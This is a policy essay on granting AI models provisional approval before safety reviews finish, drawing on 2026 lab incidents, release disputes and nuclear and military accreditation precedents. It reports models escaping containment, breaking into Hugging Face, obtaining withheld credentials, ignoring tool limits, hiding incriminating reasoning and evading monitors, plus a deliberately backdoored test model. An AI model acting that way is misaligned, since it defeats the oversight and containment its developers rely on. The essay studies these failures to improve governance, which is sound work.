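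A review of staff use would probably not have prevented the break-in. An inquiry OpenAI published on 26 August found that a model used only for research was central to the incident, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's report *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*. The model had not yet reached internal deployment in OpenAI's three-stage scheme. A company that checks models only at internal deployment can miss one that is already dangerous while its own researchers are testing it.

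The company had also been monitoring too little. Before July, it concentrated its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the break-in, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume.

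| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Staff use of the long-running model | Unwanted behaviour that tests had missed |
| July | Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use internet tools | The Hugging Face break-in |
| From 7 August | Internal work with Astra that fell short of new security controls | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability |
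| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for deployment | Time to secure research systems and extend monitoring |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment first |
| 11 days from 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A model in training reached the internet |

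Most of these pauses affected training and testing more than employees' everyday use, and they were partial. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the August pause as covering some aspects of training, and OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Still, OpenAI gave up some resources, estimating that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work it monitored.

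The decision about Astra on 7 August is the most useful one to compare with a provisional approval. OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it was still running tests. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused any internal Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter controls. A company granting provisional approval would have let the work continue while engineers brought it up to those controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting, and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first. That order makes sense because the pause would otherwise delay the research needed to end it.

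OpenAI then created two gates for employees who wanted to use Astra as a coding agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model first had to pass "blocking" alignment evaluations, then go through a period of restricted use before broader access within the company. Monitors covered all Astra sessions that involved tools and could page people with the power to stop a session. In a later policy statement, OpenAI called the evaluations a mandatory gate. If it enforced them as described, this was a staged internal release, with a review completed before each expansion of access. However, the card's section on internal deployment doesn't specify how long the restricted period lasted, how many people used the model during it or what test had to be met to end it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether employees moved to full access because of evidence or because enough time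 had passed.

On 20 September, a mistake in the network settings let a research model get onto the internet during training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家 reported. The containment had failed despite the improvements made in August. But the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before the point at which they had broken into Hugging Face. The September result is stronger evidence that the monitoring works, because the engineers built the system after July and knew what had happened then.

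By November, OpenAI had made it a general rule to review a model's safety before staff use it, as part of its three-stage scheme. OpenAI explains that it relies on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Alignment matters more once a model has broader access. Because employees will soon let the model out of its sandbox, the review before staff use has to assess alignment, which is harder than checking that the sandbox is secure.

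There is some evidence that OpenAI's tests can lead to a refusal. The company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But that decision was about public release, so it is only indirect evidence of how strict the company is about use by its own staff.

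### Warnings from staff and a lawsuit

Approval gates work only if managers give reviewers enough time. In late September 2026, The New York Times reported on emails in which two OpenAI employees warned senior managers that the company was not properly supervising its newest models during tests. Managers told them to finish the tests as quickly as possible so that models could launch on time. The employees said nobody had added the extra protections they wanted, according to Sözcü's summary of the Times report.

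The emails are consistent with what OpenAI had already admitted in August about gaps in its monitoring. OpenAI attributed the gaps to its judgement about where the greatest risks lay, while the emails suggest that release dates also influenced how it ran its tests. Both explanations could be true. Two employees' complaints do not establish how the whole company made decisions, but they do show that at least some managers heard the warning. The instruction in the emails ruled out delaying the launch, so if tests ran late, managers could only shorten them or let use begin before they ended.

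California made a broader accusation when it sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed an internal culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on these allegations, and the count of 80 is the state's own. What the state counted as an incident matters, because a company that monitors more of its models' work will find more misbehaviour.

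OpenAI announced soon after the suit that it had signed agreements with four independent assessors. It linked the agreements to commitments it had made to the White House, and they don't rebut the claim about its culture. Its best response to that claim is probably that since July it has repeatedly stopped valuable work and accepted delays, which is hard to reconcile with a culture that always puts speed first. But nearly all of that record comes from after the break-in, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI behaved before.

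### What a short first step can establish

A one-day review can catch a model that misbehaves often or readily. If Mythos Preview had agreed to steal its own weights when a security specialist asked, 24 hours would have been enough to find out. The review also happens before staff come to rely on the model, when refusing access disrupts very little.

A short review is much less likely to catch rare faults than common ones. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of sessions, testers who run *n* independent sessions will see it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If they never see it, they can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*.

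Anthropic's full behavioural audit, reported in April, used 2,300 sessions per model. If a behaviour appeared in none of them, that would suggest it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 770 sessions. In staff use, however, monitors found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clear cover-ups by early versions in fewer than 1 in a million coding transcripts.

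| True rate of a fault | Chance of seeing it in 2,300 sessions | Clean sessions needed for 95% confidence that the rate is no higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.2% | About 3 million |

The comparison is rough because a response is not a whole session, and because auditors choose situations that tempt a model to misbehave, which should make faults appear more often. But this helps only if the auditors think of the right situation. Anthropic once gave its auditors a model deliberately trained to introduce bugs into code only after working across several sessions with the same memory file, and the auditors missed the problem. The company's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour, and auditors had caught the misaligned models in all earlier exercises of this kind, so this is a specific weakness and no reason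 to abandon audits.

Replaying old work gives reviewers far more sessions without giving the model real access. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI already knew. The comparison was useful, but Astra still received some flags, and a replay can't fully show how a model would respond to people and systems that react to it. OpenAI revised its system card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

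A restricted period of real use can fill some of that gap, but the 200 employees in the invented lab would need 150 days at one session each per day to reach 30,000 sessions. If a developer plans to give staff broad access after two weeks, two weeks without a detected fault is evidence against common faults, provided that its monitors would have noticed them, but it doesn't prove that rare faults are absent. Faults are becoming harder for monitors to notice. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

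The rule for ending the first step also matters more than its length. Anthropic set its review at 24 hours and later found that the deadline had shaped what the team looked for. A developer could instead specify the evidence it needs, such as a certain number of long sessions reviewed by people, and keep the restrictions until it has that evidence. This would be slower and less predictable, and engineers would dislike it, but it would prevent a team from running fewer tests because a deadline was near.

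### Whether company frameworks bind staff use

A company's safety framework affects staff use only if its wording covers that use, and in 2026 this coverage was uneven. When OpenAI gave Astra to employees, its framework required safeguards because of the model's cyber abilities and its capacity to act alone. But at the time of the July break-in, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High and had not yet designated any model Critical, so the rule on safeguards during development did not apply to Sol, even though the model was already capable of breaking into another company.

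Much of the year's restraint was voluntary. Anthropic chose to hold its 24-hour review, and it says its policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from general release. OpenAI chose to stop its research runs after the break-in. Companies sometimes do more than their frameworks require, but they could decide differently next time without breaking any written promise.

Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Employees got Mythos Preview that same month. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary. OpenAI notes that its *Preparedness Framework* sometimes goes beyond legal requirements, and the company is largely free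 to revise those parts.

State laws add a little outside pressure. California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months. The reports go to the state's emergency services office, where one adviser reviews them, and the public can't read them. According to Transformer, even the governor could not legally force a company to act on an alarming report. Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, starting in January 2028, but the auditors will not judge whether the plans are any good. The policy researcher Mackenzie Arnold thinks the Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified as a reportable incident under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

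Legally requiring companies to follow their own plans would still help, because it would make a quiet exception for staff use riskier. It would also give companies a reason to write vaguer plans. California's lawsuit could put more pressure on OpenAI than any of these reporting rules, but the state brought it four months after the break-in, and it can't help a reviewer who needs more time before employees get the next model.

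## Releasing a model to outside users before its review is complete

A developer can withdraw an unfinished model from its own staff by changing their permissions. Withdrawing it from outside users is harder because they may have built products on it. They also have few ways to find out which tests the developer has finished, so they depend on what it publishes, usually a system card. If a new model comes out without one, there are several possible explanations.

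A developer that releases a model without a model card may not have finished its review, in which case nobody knows whether the model meets the developer's own standard. It may have finished the review but not published the results. Users are then as safe as they would be if the results were public, but they have to take the developer's word for it. Or it may have decided that its review of an earlier version was good enough for the new one, but that review is useful only to the extent that the two versions are alike. Critics tend to assume that a missing card means missing tests, and companies tend to reply that the tests exist, so the two sides often fail to address each other's points.

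A company can also finish a review on time by rushing it. The Sun Journal reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o, which it launched in 2024, into a single week. An OpenAI representative replied that the company's preparedness team had the full support of top executives. People can reasonably doubt whether a week was enough, but that is a complaint about the quality of the review, not about releasing the model before the review was complete.

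### A partner releases the model first

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, the companies agreed on capability thresholds, and any model that reached one would go to the board before its first release or before anyone built it into another product.

Within about a year, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. The test took place in 2022, and the users did not know they were using GPT-4, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

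In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, said that colleagues suspected Microsoft of putting an updated GPT-4 into Bing before anyone had tested it properly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported at the time that Microsoft denied this, but Microsoft later confirmed the test, according to Madhyamam. Companies rarely have a reason to confirm an embarrassing story they have already denied, so the basic claim is probably true. The details are less certain because they come from a summary of someone else's reporting.

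Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models the joint board has reviewed. This is compatible with the India story, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 before its public launch in March 2023 without having cleared the India test the year before. But someone who knew only about the review would reasonably conclude that it came before anyone outside the companies used the model. Readers can rule out early use only if the record gives the dates of both the review and the first outside use.

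The users in India were in a poor position to complain, because someone who doesn't know that a test is under way can report a strange answer but can't tell the testers that their new model produced it. On 23 November 2022, one of the users wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed", according to Fortune (2023). The complaint doesn't show which model wrote the reply, so the reply may not have come from the unapproved test, and the user presumably couldn't have found out.

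The board's rules covered a model's first release, and the first time members of the public use a model is the natural point to require a review. Microsoft may have seen the test as ordinary product work rather than a release, since search companies constantly try out changes on small groups of users. OpenAI's advice had little force once Microsoft had a working model and a search engine to put it in. A developer in this position can protect its review only by withholding the model until the review ends, or by getting the partner to agree in advance to wait.

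The India test was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly fire chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Employees had also complained about Altman's management style, so it is hard to say how much the test influenced the decision.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the same lawsuit about another occasion when a model may have skipped a safety board. She said Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). The jury later sided with Altman (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit founding, so the verdict doesn't show whether Murati was right.

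If her account is accurate, the claim of a waiver was false. Lawyers can say whether a contract or law requires a review, but not whether a model is dangerous. Under a rule that only the safety board can release a model from review, and only in writing, Murati could have checked the claim by asking the board.

### An experimental label

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, and labelled it "experimental". Within days, anyone with a free Gemini account could use it. Google published a short model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks after the release. Google said that it publishes a card when a model becomes generally available, and that it uses experimental releases to gather feedback before then. It also said it had already tested the model for safety.

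If that is right, Google had finished a review but not yet published it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians nevertheless signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Google and other developers had made these commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, agreeing to be open about how they assess their models' risks and to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in that work.

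Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models go through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. But Google also said that it gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release, so the institute's work can't have influenced the decision to release the model, even if it was useful later. This made Google's review incomplete only if Google required outside testing before release, and its promise to explain the role of governments did not commit it to waiting for them.

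The parliamentarians' complaint is strongest when it concerns the label "experimental". The label can be an honest warning, and it makes sense when a developer gives a model to a few hundred people who have agreed to report faults, but less sense when anyone can use the model for free. It does not change what the model can do, and most people who ask a chatbot for help with their taxes don't think they are taking part in an experiment. If a company has to publish a safety document only when a model becomes generally available, and the company decides when that is, it can postpone the document for as long as it likes. Google's delay was fairly short and there is no sign that it hurt anyone, so the main worry is that the practice could spread to more dangerous models.

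### Borrowing the review of another version

In 2026 critics complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing safety evaluations specific to it. Defenders of the release replied that Pro was probably the already tested GPT-5.4 Thinking with added software, called *scaffolding*, that makes it work through a problem several times and picks the best result. They argued that if the underlying model is safe to release, so is Pro, because the original review should have allowed for customers, including malicious ones, building their own scaffolding.

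OpenAI had made a similar argument about earlier models, though not about GPT-5.4 Pro. It referred users of o3-pro to the system card for o3, saying that both used the same underlying model. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI explained its reasoning more fully. GPT-5 Thinking Pro was GPT-5 Thinking with more computation, used to run several attempts in parallel. OpenAI therefore judged the results for the ordinary version to be "strong proxies" for the Pro version and did not repeat the safety tests.

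The same card reports that OpenAI made an exception for biology and tested the Pro version, because parallel attempts can raise scores and the ordinary version was already close to the High threshold in that area. This exception weakens the general defence of borrowed reviews, because in making it OpenAI conceded that the extra computation can make a model more capable and that the difference can matter if the tested version is near a limit.

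Reusing the ordinary model's review for the Pro version can be a mistake even when the ordinary model scores well below the developer's limit. Suppose the ordinary model completes a dangerous task in a fraction *p* of its attempts. If the Pro version makes *n* independent attempts and always recognises a successful one, it completes the task with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose also that the developer requires stronger safeguards once a system succeeds 30% of the time. If the ordinary model succeeds in 2% of attempts, a Pro version that makes ten attempts succeeds about 18% of the time, which is still below the limit. But if the ordinary model succeeds in 5% of attempts, the same Pro version succeeds about 40% of the time and needs the stronger safeguards.

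The real effect is usually smaller, because a model that fails once will often fail again for the same reason, and the software that chooses among the attempts makes mistakes. Extra computation could also make a system safer, for instance if more reasoning helps it recognise a harmful request. A developer can find out which effect is larger only by testing the Pro version or something very similar.

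Defenders argue more convincingly that releasing the Pro version adds little danger because outsiders can build something close to it themselves. Anyone with access to the ordinary model can ask it the same question ten times and have it choose the best answer. The copy would not be exact, because OpenAI doesn't show customers the model's full reasoning, so their software would have less information to use when choosing. More importantly, if customers can build strong scaffolding, the review of the ordinary model should already include tests with it. The developer would then have results for something like the Pro version and could publish them.

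In the framework it wrote for European and Californian law, OpenAI treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better scaffolding may bring out more. Such a measurement therefore cannot show that the model would stay under a limit in a stronger setup. OpenAI added another such setup with its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, an "ultra" mode that divides complex work among several copies acting as subagents. It acknowledged in the announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that no evaluation can represent every product configuration.

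Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, made a more modest demand when o3-pro came out without a card. He argued that the term "system card" exists because "the model isn't the only thing that matters", and that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should say so. This seems right, and would take almost no effort. A sentence in a system card that explains why the company did not repeat a test is a waiver, with a reason that others can dispute. OpenAI wrote such a sentence for GPT-5 but not for GPT-5.4 Pro, so outsiders can't tell whether it ran new tests on the later model privately, decided they were unnecessary, or never considered the question.

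### A government approves users one at a time

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6, a family of three models. It had planned to open the models to everyone that day, but the US government asked it to start with a limited release. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch before it happened, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request came from the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. Officials were worried about what hackers could do with the new models.

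The request had no clear legal basis. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary scheme in which developers would show their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. But OpenAI had reason to cooperate, because the Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic to withdraw its Claude Fable 5 model.

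OpenAI had been briefing officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman told staff in a memo that officials would clear access "on a customer by customer basis". Even after OpenAI had shown its plan to senior officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Altman to warn against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which cites a report in The Information. OpenAI therefore did not know whose approval would complete the review.

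OpenAI seems to have largely finished its own review. It had concluded that Sol did not reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. In tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search automatically for *universal jailbreaks*, tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. It published a system card with the preview, so the 20 companies had more information about the model than the first users of Gemini 2.5 Pro had about theirs.

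During the preview, outside human testers kept trying to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI also wanted to know how often the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. When a filter suspected misuse, it could pause the model's answer while a larger model read the conversation, which could delay or block a security engineer who was doing nothing wrong. The twenty cooperative companies in the preview were well suited to finding such problems, but much less useful for finding out what criminals would do with the model, because the government had chosen companies it trusted.

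Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the government, ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer the center's questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the models to the public. It released them on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Accounts differ on whether the government approved OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted", that the tests were voluntary, and that OpenAI alone chose the date. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) instead describes Sol and its sibling models as the first American frontier models cleared through a government access process.

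Whether the preview counts as a provisional release depends on the dispute over whether the government required its tests. If it did, OpenAI gave 20 companies access while a required review was still going on. Otherwise, OpenAI had already finished everything it had to do and chose a gradual launch. The memo about customer-by-customer approval and Lutnick's phone call make it more plausible that the tests were required. But the government's review ended without a sign-off in the sense used here, because no official has publicly taken responsibility for a decision. If the models later cause serious harm, the government can say that the release was OpenAI's choice, and OpenAI can say that it waited for the government's tests.

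The preview worked fairly well as a temporary measure. It involved few users, it ended when the extra tests did, and nobody extended it for months. The tests may also have improved the models. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and praised the government's technical abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His comments are only weak evidence of improvement, because he had good reason to be polite to officials who might delay the next release.

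Events that month cast some doubt on how well the tests had measured Sol's abilities. OpenAI had described Sol as better at helping people find and fix security flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. Twelve days after the public release, OpenAI disclosed that Sol had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in suggests that neither company nor government testers fully understood what such models could do when working together. It does not show that the public version was unsafe, because the models involved had no guardrails and a stronger unreleased one may have done much of the damage.

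### Whether approval by customer should become normal

OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. It wrote that this kind of government access process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. According to TechCentral, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he disliked the government "picking the customers".

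Testing a model can reveal something about its dangers that applies to every customer, while approving customers by name mainly controls who gets the benefits and who might misuse the model before the review is complete. The government could have tested GPT-5.6 just as well with no outside customers, or with customers OpenAI had chosen under published rules.

OpenAI doesn't object to selecting customers in principle. In August it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 that refuses fewer security requests, only to defenders it had vetted, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Days earlier, it had said that Astra's hacking abilities were the reason it was delaying that model. OpenAI picked the defenders for a stated reason, and everyone else could still use the ordinary GPT-5.6, whereas in June the government picked the customers and companies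 not on the list had to do without.

Critics from different political camps have compared the process to licensing. On the day the preview began, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary order was in practice a system of pre-approval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agreed and warned of favouritism. Without public rules, it argued, an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other's. The example is hypothetical, and the organisation often opposes the Trump administration, but secret criteria would create this risk under any president.

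De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review models with advanced hacking abilities before release. She wants them to publish the thresholds that trigger a review and to set time limits. American export rules for encryption offer a precedent. For decades the rules stated which key lengths they covered, so companies could work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

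A published time limit would have helped OpenAI's customers as well. A company left out of the preview could plan around a 30-day wait much more easily than around "the coming weeks", especially if it doesn't know why other firms got in. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, a Center for American Progress article, which models the framework covers. A later developer could be going through the same process without the public knowing its terms, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI got what it wanted.

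### What European and Californian rules allow

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets a company submit its paperwork late, but the company must finish its review before releasing a model. The code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must assess a model's most serious risks and decide that they are acceptable before putting the model on the market. By then, it must normally also give a report on the model and its risks to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models.

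Under the grace period in Measure 7.7 of the code's safety and security chapter, the company may deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must give the company's reasons for going ahead and describe any important changes in the risks. The detailed account of tests and safeguards can come later.

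This order is sensible because the company has to commit to a justification at the start, so it can't easily invent a different one after seeing how the release goes. But for three weeks, longer than the whole GPT-5.6 preview, nobody at the AI Office can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A company that had not finished its tests could use the time to finish them, and the AI Office might have trouble noticing. The good-faith condition helps, since a company that asked for the extra time with every model would start to look suspicious.

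California has no such grace period. Under Senate Bill 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. But Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law trusts companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies some power to verify their claims. A company that sets itself undemanding rules can therefore publish its report on time after a rather thin review.

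| Situation at release | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment unfinished | Breaks the code | Report still due, but the company decides which tests it needs |
| Assessment finished, results not yet out | Full report may reach the AI Office up to 15 business days late | Large developers must publish a summary by the time of release |
| Assessment done on another version | The existing report can stand if the developer considers the model similarly safe or safer | New report only if the change is substantial |

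The Californian law's definition of deployment is also open to dispute. It excludes giving a model to outsiders for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating it. This makes sense when a developer hires a laboratory to run tests. Google would struggle to use the exclusion for a free chatbot labelled experimental, because the public used it mainly for their own tasks. A preview for 20 partners is harder to classify, since OpenAI said it was partly a test of the safeguards. But those partners were also customers using the models in their own work, and OpenAI published a card anyway.

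Neither set of rules does much to settle the argument about borrowed reviews. OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether the European report on its most capable models needs an update. It won't consider one necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated version. The exception for an upcoming model saves the company from rewriting a report that will soon be out of date, but customers may keep using the old model long after the new one arrives. To show that running several attempts in parallel has not materially changed what a model can do, OpenAI will usually have to test the model that way first.

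## Setting the limits, conditions and expiry date

Whoever grants a provisional approval has the most bargaining power just before use begins, when nobody depends on the system yet and the people who want it will accept almost any terms. Adding conditions is much harder once the system is widely used, so somebody should write down the terms and sign them before the first user logs in.

The terms of a provisional approval should state who may use the system and for what, which tools and data it may access, which parts of the review are unfinished, who must finish each part, when the approval ends, what happens on that date if nobody acts, and who may renew it. These should be decided in order because, for example, nobody can choose a sensible end date without first listing the remaining work.

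### Who may use the system and what it may reach

A provisional approval can easily name the users but leave the purpose vague. The Department of Defense's *DoD Information Assurance Certification and Accreditation Process (DIACAP)* (2007), the American military's former rules for approving computer systems, avoided this by separating permission to test a system from permission to operate it. An authority to test let people try a system with live data or on a working network, but only for tests they could not practically run elsewhere. Using the system for real work required at least an *interim authority to operate*, which had its own time limits, and the rules forbade using a test authority to avoid the checks required for operation.

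An AI lab can't separate testing from work so neatly, because it learns about a model partly by having staff use it for real work. But it can ask whether the 200 engineers in the invented case would use the model in the same way if nobody were collecting evidence. If so, the trial is ordinary use and shouldn't get easier terms because it is called a test.

Limits on tools and data work best when the lab builds them into the model's permissions. Instructions are weaker. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, posted results on GitHub after the company had told it to use only Slack. Permissions can also fail, as when Mythos Preview obtained credentials that Anthropic had withheld, so each limit needs monitoring to detect breaches. The terms should also cover copies of the model. OpenAI, for example, encrypted Astra's checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and tightened access to them.

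Somebody must also be able to check each condition. A lab can't easily tell whether engineers kept a model away from "sensitive work", but it can tell whether the model had permission to change the main code repository. Conditions can also limit how much engineers depend on the model. If the lab had forbidden them to build it into their scripts, withdrawing it on day 14 would have annoyed them without stopping their work.

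### What remains unfinished, and who has to finish it

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has published an unusually clear list of unfinished work. ONR can assess a reactor design before anyone has permission to build it at a particular site. It began assessing several designs in 2007 and was due to finish in mid-2011, a date based mainly on national energy policy. About halfway through, it became clear the regulators could not resolve every technical issue in time, according to World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing* (2011).

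On 14 December 2011 the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued interim acceptances for two reactor designs. The Engineer's *Two UK nuclear reactor plans receive interim acceptance* reported that the EPR, from the French companies EDF and Areva, still had 31 open issues and the AP1000, from the American company Westinghouse, had 51. ONR's *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the AP1000® Reactor* (2011) lists all 51 in an annex, including fire and flooding inside the plant, the justification for a new type of steel-and-concrete wall, and the lessons of that year's accident at Fukushima. Each issue has a title, a reference number and a revision number, which makes it hard to claim later that it required less. Westinghouse had to resolve them all and had already submitted plans for doing so. The interim acceptance was valid for ten years.

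Neither company could start building its reactor. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (2011) said in its report on the EPR that the interim acceptance did not itself permit any further step in constructing a power station. It told Westinghouse that it did not intend to allow safety-related construction of the reactor and its surrounding systems until the company had resolved every issue and received final acceptance. Under the definitions used here, interim acceptance was barely a provisional approval, because it let nobody build, use or sell anything. But it gave the companies public evidence that their designs were close to acceptable, which presumably helped them with investors and customers.

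EDF and Areva finished within a year. In December 2012 the regulators closed 12 issues together, leaving one open (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Twelve more issues closed on UK EPR reactor design*, 2012). Assessors closed that one on 7 December (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Last issue with UK EPR reactor confirmed as closed*, 2012), and the energy minister welcomed the final acceptance six days later (Hayes, *Written Ministerial Statement*, 2012). But Westinghouse halted work on its issues until it had a British customer, and the AP1000 did not receive final acceptance until March 2017.

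The AP1000's interim acceptance therefore stayed interim for more than five years. An interim decision can safely last a long time only if it permits very little. The wait delayed Westinghouse but put nobody in Britain at risk, because nobody there was building or running an AP1000. If the invented lab left its alignment tests open for five years, its staff would be using a model of unknown safety the whole time.

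Even the British arrangement let a project gain momentum before approval. World Nuclear News reported that site preparation for an EPR at Hinkley Point was already beginning under local planning permission. EDF could spend money there while ONR withheld consent, and this kind of investment worried Justice Douglas in the Detroit case.

The reactor companies also had a strong reason to resolve their open issues, because they could not build until those issues were closed. In an AI lab, the engineers who want the model already have it, and the testers may have little control over their own time. Each unfinished test therefore needs a named person to run it and a named manager to supply the staff and computing power. The Department of Defense had a similar rule. Anyone requesting an interim authority had to submit a plan listing each weakness, its fix, the resources and the completion dates,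 and the fixes had to be achievable before the authority expired. Fixed weaknesses stayed on the list, so later reviewers could see how long each fix had taken.

### When permission ends and who may renew it

An interim authority to operate lasted at most 180 days. The accrediting official, who decided whether a system could run, could grant several in a row, up to a total of 360 days. This official could not be the manager responsible for the system or report to that manager. If serious weaknesses remained after 360 days, the official would normally deny authorisation, and a system already in operation then had to stop immediately.

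A system could run past the cap only if the accrediting official certified in writing that the mission depended on it and the chief information officer of the military service or agency approved. The chief information officer could not delegate this decision. The rules set no separate limit on how long the system could then run, so in practice the cap was the point at which the decision moved to someone more senior. That is still valuable, provided that officials do not let systems run past the cap without this approval.

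Older army rules were tighter, allowing interim approval for 90 days and one extension of up to 90 more, according to the US Army's *Interim Approval to Operate Before Accreditation*, a training text. The unit and the official also had to agree on a date for full accreditation, and the interim approval expired if the unit missed it. The specimen letter in the US Army's *Example of an Interim Approval to Operate Before Accreditation* grants only 45 days. Granting less than the maximum is a good habit to teach, because officials who always grant the full period have stopped asking how long the remaining work will take.

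The Department of Defense also warned officials against granting full authorisation only to systems with no planned changes, and called the result an "abuse" of interim status. AI labs could easily make the same mistake, since they are usually already training each model's successor. If a planned improvement were enough to justify provisional approval, a lab could keep renewing it indefinitely.

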